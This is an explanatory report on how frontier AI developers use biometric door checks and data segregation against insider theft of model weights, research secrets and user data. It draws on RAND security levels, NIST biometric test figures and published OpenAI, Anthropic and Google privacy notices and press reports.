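# Biometric access controls and data segregation at frontier AI developers

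## What insiders at an AI developer could take, and the basic terms

Biometric access control uses a bodily feature, such as a fingerprint, face or iris, to check who someone is before a door opens or a computer unlocks. Data segregation keeps different kinds of data in separate systems, each with its own list of people who may use it. Companies that build the most capable AI models use both to limit what insiders can copy, read or overhear. Most of the public detail concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

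An insider here means anyone with legitimate access to a company's premises, systems or information, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Insiders could take four kinds of things, which differ so much in size and in how many people handle them every day that a control that protects one can be nearly useless for another.

### Four kinds of asset

Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A copy is enough to run the model. Developers that keep their weights secret seldom publish the size, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3, which gives an idea of the scale. The model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and the files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on a portable drive. Copying the files over a connection of one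 gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. A security team could notice hours of heavy traffic, but the size of the weights will not stop a thief if nobody is watching.

Many people at an AI developer use the model daily, but few need a copy of its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), pointed out that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. Staff can prompt the model or run experiments on it through software that does not give them the weights. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of training the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers that make up the weights fit), which they may be able to work out from the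 weights, and enough computing power to run the model. They can then use it without any of the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and results that would help a rival build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes secrets ranging from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The study found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. For example, experts at the study's workshop said that an idea as compact as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

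Many more people need access to research secrets than to model weights. Researchers devise a method, engineers make it run at scale, IT staff maintain the systems that hold it, and managers see it in presentations. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, although it is not itself a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had a lasting advantage with any language model they could train, but they would also have needed their own chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who had them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival one year behind in methods needs nearly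 three times the computing power for the same result.

Training data, the text and other material from which a model learns, takes up more space than the weights. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. The people who collect, clean and mix the data need access to it, as do the programs that run the training, but a researcher who studies the finished model often doesn't. Much of the data is also available elsewhere, because developers scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A thief therefore gains mainly the data that no one else holds and the benefit of the work that went into selecting the dataset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of an algorithmic insight excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of cleaning and curating data. For a well-funded rival, these methods may well be worth more than the data, and they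 are far easier to take.

The last kind is users' conversations with the models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. If each of them left only ten kilobytes of text a week, a few typed pages, the store would grow by seven terabytes a week. But a thief doesn't need to take much of it, since a photograph of one screen can be enough to hurt the person who typed the words. Few employees need to read any particular conversation for their work. A thief gains private facts about individuals, which are useful for blackmail, and sometimes another organisation's secrets. The acting director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts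 AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). The developer loses its lead when weights or research secrets leak, but most of the harm from leaked conversations falls on users, who have no say in how the company controls access.

### Malicious, careless, coerced and impersonated insiders

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Including people who no longer have access matters for research secrets, because former employees may still remember them.

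A malicious insider means to do harm or to profit. CISA lists grievances over promotion, bonuses or dismissal among the motives, and notes that some people steal intellectual property in the false hope of advancing their careers. RAND also describes planted candidates, whom an intelligence service trains to be strong applicants before the company has heard of them, and who then pass the interviews and receive genuine badges.

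Careless insiders do not intend harm. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, such as by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and emailing a confidential document to a competitor. The CISA director's upload doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security allowed it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people without bad intent.

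Coerced insiders act under threat. RAND describes a common trap in which a recruiter talks an employee into a small improper act, such as copying one file, then reveals how serious it was and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps helping. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, 2024) notes that authoritarian governments can also pressure their citizens who work abroad. Some recruits never learn whom they are helping. RAND warns that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might be told that the plan is to slow it down.

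An impersonated insider is a real member of staff whose identity an outsider has used, through a stolen password, a hijacked laptop or a convincing uniform. Security Magazine uses the term "compromised insiders" for people whose credentials or devices an attacker has taken over. RAND describes an in-person case in which attackers posing as overnight janitors at the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed devices that record keystrokes.

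In practice the categories overlap, since it is often a careless employee who holds the door for the impostor. (Anthropic divides insiders differently, into basic and sophisticated.) Separating these categories is still useful because a biometric check directly addresses only the impostor, since it can expose someone carrying another person's badge. Malicious and coerced employees have the right fingerprint, so a company has to rely on limiting what each person can reach and noticing what they do with it.

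### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated person or program may enter, read or do. People often confuse the two because a door appears to do both at once.

An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities might work in a locked room. At the door she holds up her badge and puts a finger on a sensor. The reader authenticates her by matching the scan to the record it holds for her. The lock opens only after the door system finds her name on the list for that room, a step called authorisation. At her desk she logs in with a password and a small hardware key, and the computer network authenticates her again. She can open a file of test results because her project's list gives her the right to read it. However, she can't open the folder that holds the model's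 weights. The server has confirmed her identity, but nobody put her on the list for that folder because her job does not require the weights.

A thief with her badge can defeat authentication at a door that has no fingerprint sensor. Authorisation failures are harder to notice, and better sensors don't prevent them. They happen when a manager adds a whole department to the access list because that is easier than choosing names, or when nobody removes her from the list after she changes teams.

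### RAND's five levels

Companies and researchers take much of their vocabulary on this subject from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights, into nine categories. These range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and one category covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation, and matched each with a security level that should stop it.

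| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access controls and logs for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only; guarded data centres; visitor logs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much more access | Interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
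| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output; a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's scheme covers insiders only from SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from its SL2 threat model, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company that meets SL2 has shown very little about its defences against its own staff. At SL3, RAND put insiders and criminal hackers in one class because robust defence against either costs about the same, and it had in mind an insider such as a disgruntled senior researcher with modest means. Security staff may be unable to tell that person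 from a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service has placed and supports, but the second has the resources of RAND's fourth or fifth class of attacker. It therefore seems that a company could honestly claim SL3 and still be vulnerable to a researcher with that backing.

RAND intended the levels as a starting point for security teams, not a formal standard. Its experts agreed far more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels, and in 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. Later work still uses the labels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its terminology from the RAND report, and RAND has issued a detailed control set for SL3 since the 2024 report.

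Two of RAND's recommendations matter most for insider threats. The first is to gather all copies of the weights on a small number of systems with access controls and monitoring. One forgotten copy on a less secure machine undoes the protection of all the others, and RAND treats centralisation as a precondition for many further controls. The second is to cut the number of people with authorised access. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To ease this conflict, RAND proposes a restricted interface, which lets many people use a model while very few can access the weights file. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) said that neither measure was in wide use and that companies could adopt both within a year.

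This advice suits an asset kept in one place, but research secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five levels to these secrets, with 44 attack vectors instead of 38, they had to replace the main remedy with compartmentalisation, which means dividing the information so that few people ever hold all of it. Their experts ranked human channels, such as recruitment and careless talk, above every other threat. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

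Each control that limits what insiders can take has one of four main purposes. Badges, passwords and biometric checks verify who a person is. Access lists, the division of research by project, and rules requiring a second person to approve sensitive requests determine what that person may see. Caps on the speed of outgoing data and network rules that block unapproved connections limit what can leave. Logs, automated alerts and investigators help the company notice when something goes wrong. A company's insider-risk programme combines access rules, monitoring and investigation with vetting, which tries to keep the wrong people from getting a badge.

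## How a biometric check works and where it fails

No two scans of the same finger are identical. The finger may land at a slightly different angle, the skin may be drier, or the last person may have left a smear on the glass. A biometric system therefore calculates how similar two measurements are, rather than requiring an exact match as it would for a password. It then applies a rule to turn that number into a yes or a no, and the answer is sometimes wrong. Fingerprints are the most relevant case for AI developers, since OpenAI reportedly uses fingerprint scanners at some doors.

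### From enrolment to log entry

The process begins with enrolment. A security officer checks a new employee's identity documents, and the employee places a finger on a scanner, usually several times. If an impostor enrols under the employee's name, every later check will accept the impostor as that employee.

Software then extracts features from the image, which in a fingerprint are mainly the points where a ridge ends or splits. The software turns these into a biometric template, a numerical summary that it compares with later scans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software. In its *Proprietary Fingerprint Template (PFT) Evaluation III*, a program that the French company IDEMIA submitted in June 2026 typically took about half a second to create a template of about 15 kilobytes.

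At a locked door, the employee holds up her badge, which identifies the stored template to use, and puts her finger on the reader. The software makes a template from the new scan and compares it with the stored one, which took IDEMIA's program about five thousandths of a second. If the resulting similarity score reaches a threshold the company set in advance, the system accepts her as the badge's owner and moves on to authorisation. Finally, the system logs the time, the door, the badge and the result. The log should include failures, because a run of rejected scans on one badge may be the first sign that someone has stolen it.

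### Two kinds of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects. At a door, a false match can admit a stranger and a false non-match keeps out an employee. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. *IREX 10*, a NIST programme of iris-recognition tests, explains that an operator can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other.

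IDEMIA's results on two sets of police fingerprints give an idea of the price:

| False match rate | False non-match rate, Arizona prints | False non-match rate, Los Angeles County prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |

Making the system a hundred times less likely to accept a stranger raised wrongful rejections by half in one set and roughly doubled them in the other. That trade-off suits a company with secrets to protect. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to US government systems, note that operators usually favour a low false match rate, because someone who is wrongly rejected can try again or use another method.

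Other software does about as well. In MINEX III, NIST's test of fingerprint software for US government identity cards, the leading entries wrongly rejected between 0.18% and 0.49% of genuine one-finger comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. For faces, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a program ranked 112th among more than 350 wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine comparisons at a stricter false match rate of 1 in a million.

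All of these tests use stored images. An employee at a real door who has wet hands or is in a hurry will probably give a worse scan, so error rates there are likely to be higher. They also depend on the finger. When IDEMIA's program compared flat impressions from Los Angeles County, the kind a door reader takes, it wrongly rejected 1.5% of left middle fingers but only 0.3% of left thumbs. Combining the scores from both index fingers lowered the rate to 0.15%, from 0.6% for the right one alone and 1% for the left.

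### A hypothetical door with 5,000 enrolled people

Suppose a developer has enrolled 5,000 people and set its readers to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A man who has stolen a badge tries his own finger at the door. The reader compares it only with the template linked to that badge, so he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

Some doors do without the badge. The employee only shows a finger or a face, and the system searches all the templates for a match. This is convenient, but at the same setting it's far weaker, because an outsider now gets 5,000 chances at once. Each comparison correctly rejects him with probability 0.9999, so the chance that at least one of them wrongly accepts him is:

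1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.39

That is about 39%, and he didn't need to steal anything. The log will also contain the name of an employee who was elsewhere.

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of real people, but it shows how much stricter a search has to be. To bring the outsider's chance back down to 0.01%, the company would need a false match rate of about 1 in 50 million per comparison. Iris recognition with both eyes can reach that range. In a 2018 NIST test, the most accurate program searched 160,000 enrolled people with one false alarm per 1,000 searches, or about one per 160 million comparisons. It missed 0.67% of the people it should have found. NIST expects the right match to be harder to find in a larger database, so the task gets harder as a company grows.

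The calculation also assumes a random stranger. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes face-matching tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in which the median system wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones. The same factor would raise a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. A thief who can choose whose badge to steal could therefore improve the odds of passing the check by picking someone of the same sex, age and background.

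Biometric readers sometimes reject authorized people. At a false non-match rate of 2% and 3,000 entries a day, about 60 entries fail at the first scan. If second attempts failed independently at the same rate, only one or two people a day would still be outside. In practice, some failures repeat because their cause persists. A person who blinked at an iris camera will probably pass the next time, but a cook with a burnt fingertip will probably fail a fingerprint scan again.

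Employees the sensor still rejects need another way in, such as a guard who compares their face with the photo on the badge. This fallback can become the weakest route into the building. An impostor with a stolen badge can fail the sensor check on purpose, then complain to a guard who has already let in dozens of employees that morning. If guards let through 2% of such impostors, his chance of getting in is 200 times what it would be with the sensor alone. A stricter threshold sends more people to the guard, so beyond some point it may make the building easier to enter. The company could make the fallback as demanding as the sensor, for example by having the guard phone the employee's manager, but it would need enough guards to do this.

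### Fake fingers and faces

A false match rate measures how often a system accepts impostors who present their own finger or face. An attacker with a copy of an employee's finger is much more likely to be accepted. Copies are possible because, as NIST points out, biometric features are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on the things they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture the pattern of an iris.

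The defence is a liveness test, which specialists call presentation attack detection. It looks for signs that the sensor is reading a living body and not a mould, mask or picture. The CPNI, then the British government's adviser on physical security, told organisations that biometric door systems must have one, according to Biometric Update's *Guide published to aid biometric authentication in automatic access control deployment*.

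Protection against fake fingerprints depends heavily on the product. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of a competition for software that detects such fakes. The researchers made copies of fingerprints from materials such as latex and glue, scanned them on two optical readers, and gave the images to three systems that had to check both liveness and identity. The finger's owner cooperated in making some of the copies. For others, the researchers photographed fingerprints left on a phone screen and built a mould from the photograph.

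Dermalog's system accepted 50.7% of the fakes as the real user, and JIIOV Technology's accepted 16.5%. Each also rejected about 19% of genuine users. The third system, from the Federal University of São Paulo, accepted only 0.22% of the fakes but rejected 99.7% of genuine users, far too many for practical use. A supplier's acceptance rate for fakes is therefore meaningless without the rejection rate for genuine users.

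JIIOV's system wrongly matched only 0.11% of ordinary impostors, so a fake finger made an attacker about 150 times as likely to be accepted. The system accepted around 5% of copies made with the finger owner's help, but between 26% and 30% of copies made from prints left on phone screens, which an outsider is more likely to have. The entries were research systems that judged images by software alone, and they were tested on fakes for which the organisers had supplied no training examples. A commercial door reader may have extra sensors for detecting fakes and do better, so these percentages are not estimates for any company's doors.

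An attacker may also bypass the sensor and feed false data into the connection behind it, which is called an injection attack. Orrù and colleagues tested a related attack, making small digital changes to images of fake fingers. For one mould material, the share of fakes that JIIOV's liveness test missed rose from 49% to 79%. NIST advises organisations to verify that the data comes from a known, intact sensor.

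Face systems vary just as widely. DHS tested 18 liveness products for remote identity verification (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Twelve were passive, meaning they analyse the picture without asking the person to do anything. Only one of these, from Paravision, kept missed attacks below the DHS limit. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

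The other six products were active, meaning the user had to do something during the check. Three of them kept missed attacks within the limit. One missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. IDEMIA's active product missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and a check took 23 seconds on average. That wait is tolerable for someone opening a bank account, but 3,000 such checks would occupy a single door for about 19 hours.

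A buyer who doesn't ask for test results takes a considerable risk. In an earlier DHS test, the median product missed 2% of attacks that used screens or printed photos, but one missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

### NIST's requirements

NIST published the current revision of its login rules, SP 800-63B-4, in July 2025. The rules cover access to US government systems over a network, so they don't govern office doors, but they give exact figures to compare a private company's system against. They distinguish requirements from recommendations.

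| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | Must |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Should |
| Liveness test for faces | Required before the system accepts a face | Must |
| Liveness test for fingerprints and irises | Advised | Should |
| Fakes that the system accepts as the real user | Below 7% in testing | Should |
| Failed attempts in a row | At most 5, or 10 with a good liveness test; then a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to 50 or 100 in total | Must |
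| Second factor | A physical device, such as a security key, alongside the biometric | Must |
| Alternative | A way to log in without biometrics | Must |
| Voice recognition | Banned | Must |

NIST used to allow a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the stricter limit partly to better technology. The system must meet the new limit with one fixed threshold for all demographic groups, because NIST considers separate thresholds unworkable.

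The limit on attempts matters because each try is another chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, fifty independent tries would give an impostor a total chance of about 0.5%. Repeated scans of one finger are not independent, but an impostor can try up to ten different fingers.

NIST's rules are less strict for fingerprint systems than for face systems. A fingerprint system can comply without any liveness test, although a passable mould would then defeat the sensor. In that case, the requirement for a physical device protects the login. NIST requires the device because a false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, so it can't provide enough confidence by itself. For the same reason, the door to a sensitive room should not open to a face or finger alone. An attacker who must also steal an employee's badge and use it before she reports the loss has a much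 harder job than one who needs only a copy of her finger.

### Where the company keeps the template

A central database is the simplest arrangement to manage, because employees enrol once for all doors and security staff can delete a template as soon as someone leaves. It is also the only arrangement that lets employees open doors without a badge. But one break-in could expose every employee's template, and employees can't change their fingerprints as they would a password. NIST notes that some methods of protecting templates let an organisation revoke them, but few products offer these methods.

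NIST advises organisations to compare scans on the user's device, because an attack on a central system can affect many more people. An organisation that uses a central system must confirm that the sensor is genuine before taking a scan, and must send the data over a protected connection.

The company can instead store each employee's template on their badge. The reader takes a scan, compares it with the template on the badge and keeps neither. Someone who steals a badge gets one person's template at most. The company has to sign the template digitally, or a forger could copy an employee's badge, replace the template with his own and pass the check with his own finger.

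In a compromise between the two, the employer stores the template but can't use it without a secret that the employee holds. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, recognises all three arrangements, according to Dastra's *Workplace access control with person over template control*. Proskauer's *French DPA Issues Robust Model Regulation for Biometric Access Controls* reports that CNIL accepts central databases only for critical environments. A room from which someone could copy model weights might well qualify.

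With a phone or security key, the device itself holds both the template and a secret cryptographic key, which a matching finger unlocks. The device then uses the cryptographic key to answer a random challenge from the company's server, which checks the answer. The server receives no biometric data, and NIST requires the device to erase each scan immediately after use. An attacker in another country who has only an employee's password can't log in, because he has neither the device nor the employee's finger.

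When a device checks the fingerprint, the company doesn't know whose finger unlocked it. Many phones let their owner register several fingers, and one of them could be a colleague's. This matters if employees share access willingly. US prosecutors say a Google engineer had a colleague scan his badge while the engineer was in China. A door reader would prevent this if it used a fingerprint template from a supervised enrolment. A phone would prevent it only if the company also supervised enrolment on the phone and blocked later changes to the registered fingerprints.

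### Tailgating and entry airlocks

A door reader checks one person, but several can enter while the door is open. Tailgating means following an authorised person through before the door closes, and it works equally well however good the sensor is. Employees often hold the door because it feels rude to shut it on someone whose hands are full. The log then shows one entry when two people went in.

An entry airlock, also known as a mantrap, is a small chamber between two doors that can't both be open at once. An employee opens the outer door with her badge and steps inside. After the outer door closes, a scale in the floor or an overhead camera checks that she is alone, and she puts her finger on a reader. The inner door opens only if both checks pass. If either fails, a guard can speak to whoever is in the chamber.

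Airlocks are slow. If each passage takes ten seconds, 3,000 entries would occupy one airlock for more than eight hours, and nearly everyone arrives at about the same time. Airlocks also need an exception for wheelchair users and a release for fires, and both create openings that guards have to watch. An airlock therefore makes more sense in front of a server room that twenty people use than at the main entrance. Turnstiles are faster and make tailgating easier to notice, although a determined person can squeeze through with someone else or jump over.

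### Insiders who pass the check

A biometric check can stop someone with a borrowed badge or a stolen password, but its protection ends once the check is over. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop can wait until she has logged in and then use her open connection.

Malicious and coerced employees pass a fingerprint check because they use their own fingers. A better sensor doesn't help, since a lower false non-match rate only means that it admits them more reliably.

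Investigators can use a biometric log to establish with fair confidence who was in a room and when. An employee whose badge opened the door on the night of a theft can say she had lost it, but that excuse is much weaker if the reader also matched her finger. Investigators need computer records to find out what she copied there.

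## Where AI developers use biometric checks, and employees' rights over the data

Public information about physical access controls at AI developers comes mainly from staff privacy notices, a few press reports and job advertisements. The notices are the best evidence, because an employer that misdescribes the data it collects from staff can get into legal trouble. Press reports that rely on unnamed sources are weaker. Job advertisements are weaker still, because they describe what a company wants someone to build, which may not exist yet.

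### OpenAI's offices

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had overhauled its security to protect its technology from spies. Diario Financiero's *OpenAI refuerza su seguridad tras amenazas de espionaje extranjero*, a Spanish version of the report, describes rooms in OpenAI's offices that staff can enter only by scanning a fingerprint. It also describes tighter physical security at OpenAI's data centres, computers isolated from other networks, and "tenting", which limits a project's information to staff admitted to that project.

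The sources said the first changes came in the summer of 2024 and that OpenAI moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces a passage in which one person said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". Fingerprint readers do not prevent distillation, because a rival can do it remotely through the public product. OpenAI added other measures against that. The readers make more sense as a response to espionage in general, which US authorities had warned technology start-ups about in 2024.

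OpenAI had also brought in new security leaders in 2024. Dane Stuckey became chief information security officer in October, after holding the same post at Palantir, a data company that does much of its work for the US military and government. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board to help oversee defences against cyberattacks. Both appointments came before DeepSeek's release, so neither can have been a reaction to it.

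OpenAI told the Financial Times that no particular incident had prompted the changes. "We're investing heavily in our security and privacy programs," a spokesperson said, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. In the published reply, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the reported use of fingerprint readers.

Other outlets soon repeated the claim, but City AM, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* were all summarising the Financial Times, so they add no independent confirmation. McKay's list of key points also broadens the claim slightly, to scanners controlling "office access", although McKay later writes that they control only certain areas.

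OpenAI's privacy policy for US and Canadian staff, dated 1 February 2023, was better evidence and had been public for more than two years. It listed "fingerprint and handprint scans for employee-only access to OpenAI office" (OpenAI, 2023). The list covered data collected in the previous 12 months, so the company was already scanning fingers by early 2023. The unnamed sources seem to have added in 2025 that particular rooms inside the building had their own readers. That is an inference from two short descriptions, and the company's lawyers may have used the word "office" loosely.

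In October, OpenAI (2023) issued a global notice for staff and applicants that gives building access and security as the purpose of collecting biometric data. OpenAI's *Employee Data Privacy/Fair Processing Notice*, for staff in Ireland, uses the same wording. An April 2026 copy of an OpenAI job advertisement still links to the global notice, which suggests that the company had not replaced it by then.

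Neither the US policy nor the newspaper report covers details that affect how well such readers work, such as whether they test for fake fingers and what happens to an employee they reject. It also matters whether staff show a badge, because a reader that searches every template is far more likely to admit a stranger than one that checks only the badge holder's. Limiting each room's reader to a short list of people would reduce that risk. With 50 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger would have about a 0.5% chance of being admitted.

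Later events offer only indirect evidence about the biometric readers. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). If the allegation is true, whatever lock or rule protected the room did not keep him out. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a copy of a New York Times article, adds that OpenAI gradually limited his access to systems and offices during the investigation. The company can evidently restrict one employee's access without dismissing him first.

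Reuters published a longer account in November 2026, reporting the complaints of five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. The article, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, deals mostly with how many employees could read code and research documents, and does not mention fingerprint readers. OpenAI's statement on security for foreign governments that want to host its systems does not mention them either. In it, the company promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and lists physical security and insider threats among its investments, but does not describe how it controls entry through doors.

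### Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers employees and contractors in the United States, mentions biometric information only in connection with products, which staff can help develop and test by volunteering their voices or faces. For security, the policy lists cameras, computer logs and location data, which Anthropic may use in connection with access to sites and systems.

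Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025) covers entry logs and camera recordings in its section on physical access to the company's premises. It does not list biometrics among the sensitive data that Anthropic may need from staff. The company uses identity details, including a photograph, to grant access to its premises or computer systems. This suggests an ordinary photo badge, although the notice does not mention one.

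Anthropic therefore probably did not scan fingers or faces at its own office doors when it wrote these notices in February and October 2025. This inference is limited because the notices give examples rather than complete inventories, and a landlord who runs the readers in a shared lobby would collect the data instead of Anthropic. Anthropic could also require staff to unlock a phone or security key with a fingerprint, but it would have no biometric data to declare because the template would stay on the device.

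Anthropic's European notice gives retention periods of 90 days for camera recordings and eight months for access logs. Another line in the notice's table gives the whole period of employment for information about access to premises and IT systems, so it is unclear which period applies to a record of someone opening a door. The difference could matter if a theft goes unnoticed for a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) advertised for an engineer to work on stricter security in short research projects, several of which involve "physical secure facilities on-site" at its San Francisco office. In one project, the company wants to measure how much productivity falls in a mock research environment under extreme isolation and physical security controls. The advertisement is good evidence that Anthropic has such facilities or is preparing them, but it doesn't mention fingerprint or face readers,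 so it is poor evidence of how people get in.

Another advertisement, Anthropic's *Security Development Project Specialist*, concerns new offices around the world, from ordinary ones to "specialized facilities requiring high security complexity". The specialist designs each office's security to suit its use and its AI Safety Level, a term from Anthropic's scale of safeguards for increasingly capable models. The advertisement lists experience with SCIFs, the rooms in which the US government allows people to handle classified information, as a desirable qualification. Anthropic may intend to copy parts of such rooms, or it may just want someone who has managed difficult building projects.

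Headlines about Anthropic and biometrics can mislead, because some concern its customers rather than access to its offices. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a rule requiring some users whose accounts the company has flagged to submit an identity document and a selfie. The company's spokesperson said this would affect a small subset of users.

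### Google's face-recognition test

Google has tried using biometrics differently, with cameras that detect people who should not be on site. Newsio's *Google is testing facial recognition technology for campus security* (2024), which carries CNBC's reporting, describes a test at an office in Kirkland, near Seattle. The details come from a document about the test, and Google confirmed some of them to CNBC, so the evidence is stronger than an anonymous tip.

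The document refers to procedures for identifying, reporting and possibly removing "known unauthorized persons". Such a system presumably compares faces at the entrance with a list of people Google has already decided to exclude. It might catch a dismissed employee who returns with a grudge, but not an unsuspected spy or a current employee who intends to copy research, because neither would be on the list. The purpose seems to have been physical safety rather than protecting model weights. Google said it aimed to keep its people and spaces safe, and the article mentions the 2018 shooting at YouTube's office.

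People entering the Kirkland building could not opt out of the screening. Google's document described the data as "strictly for immediate use and not stored". Employees could fill in a form to stop the company storing their ID images. Google told CNBC that it had used badge photos in the test but would not do so in future. The trial took place at one site in 2024, and it does not show what Google does elsewhere or what it does now.

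Practices at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google vary too much to infer from them what Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI do at their offices.

### Data centres

Most people entering a data centre are technicians, guards and builders, and many of them do not work for the AI developer. The large cloud companies publish more about these buildings than AI developers do about their offices. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all say that a person must pass a guarded perimeter, a controlled entrance and at least one further check before reaching the servers. Google and Microsoft say that these layers include biometric checks. These are company statements about a general standard, and they do not show that every check works in every building.

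A developer that rents computing power in such a building benefits from these checks, including the guards and readers, without paying for them separately. But the operator decides which technicians go on the access list and how soon to remove those who leave. The operator also collects the technicians' fingerprints or iris scans, so the developer's own privacy notices would not normally mention them. Anthropic's notices don't mention them, but we can't infer from this whether the data centres that run Claude use biometric checks.

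Both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want more control than a tenant usually has. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had increased physical security at its data centres by July 2025. The only change identified in the published accounts is stricter entry rules, which The Decoder mentioned.

The evidence for Anthropic is also a job advertisement, *Data Center Physical Security Lead*. It describes a manager responsible for every "Anthropic-spec" data centre, a phrase that implies the company sets its own requirements for these buildings. The manager would combine access control, cameras, intrusion detection and perimeter security into one design. The work starts when construction does, which makes sense because a builder could hide a device in a wall before anyone installs a door reader. Anthropic doesn't mention biometrics here either, although "access control" could easily include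 them.

### Illinois, California and European law

An employer's legal duties when it scans employees' fingerprints depend on where those employees work. The best-known American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a fingerprint, an employer must tell the employee in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the employee's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

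The act gives employees more information than choice, because an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. The act has force because employees can sue. It sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, which The State of AI gives as a range. An employer that scanned 5,000 people without a release could therefore owe between $5 million and $25 million.

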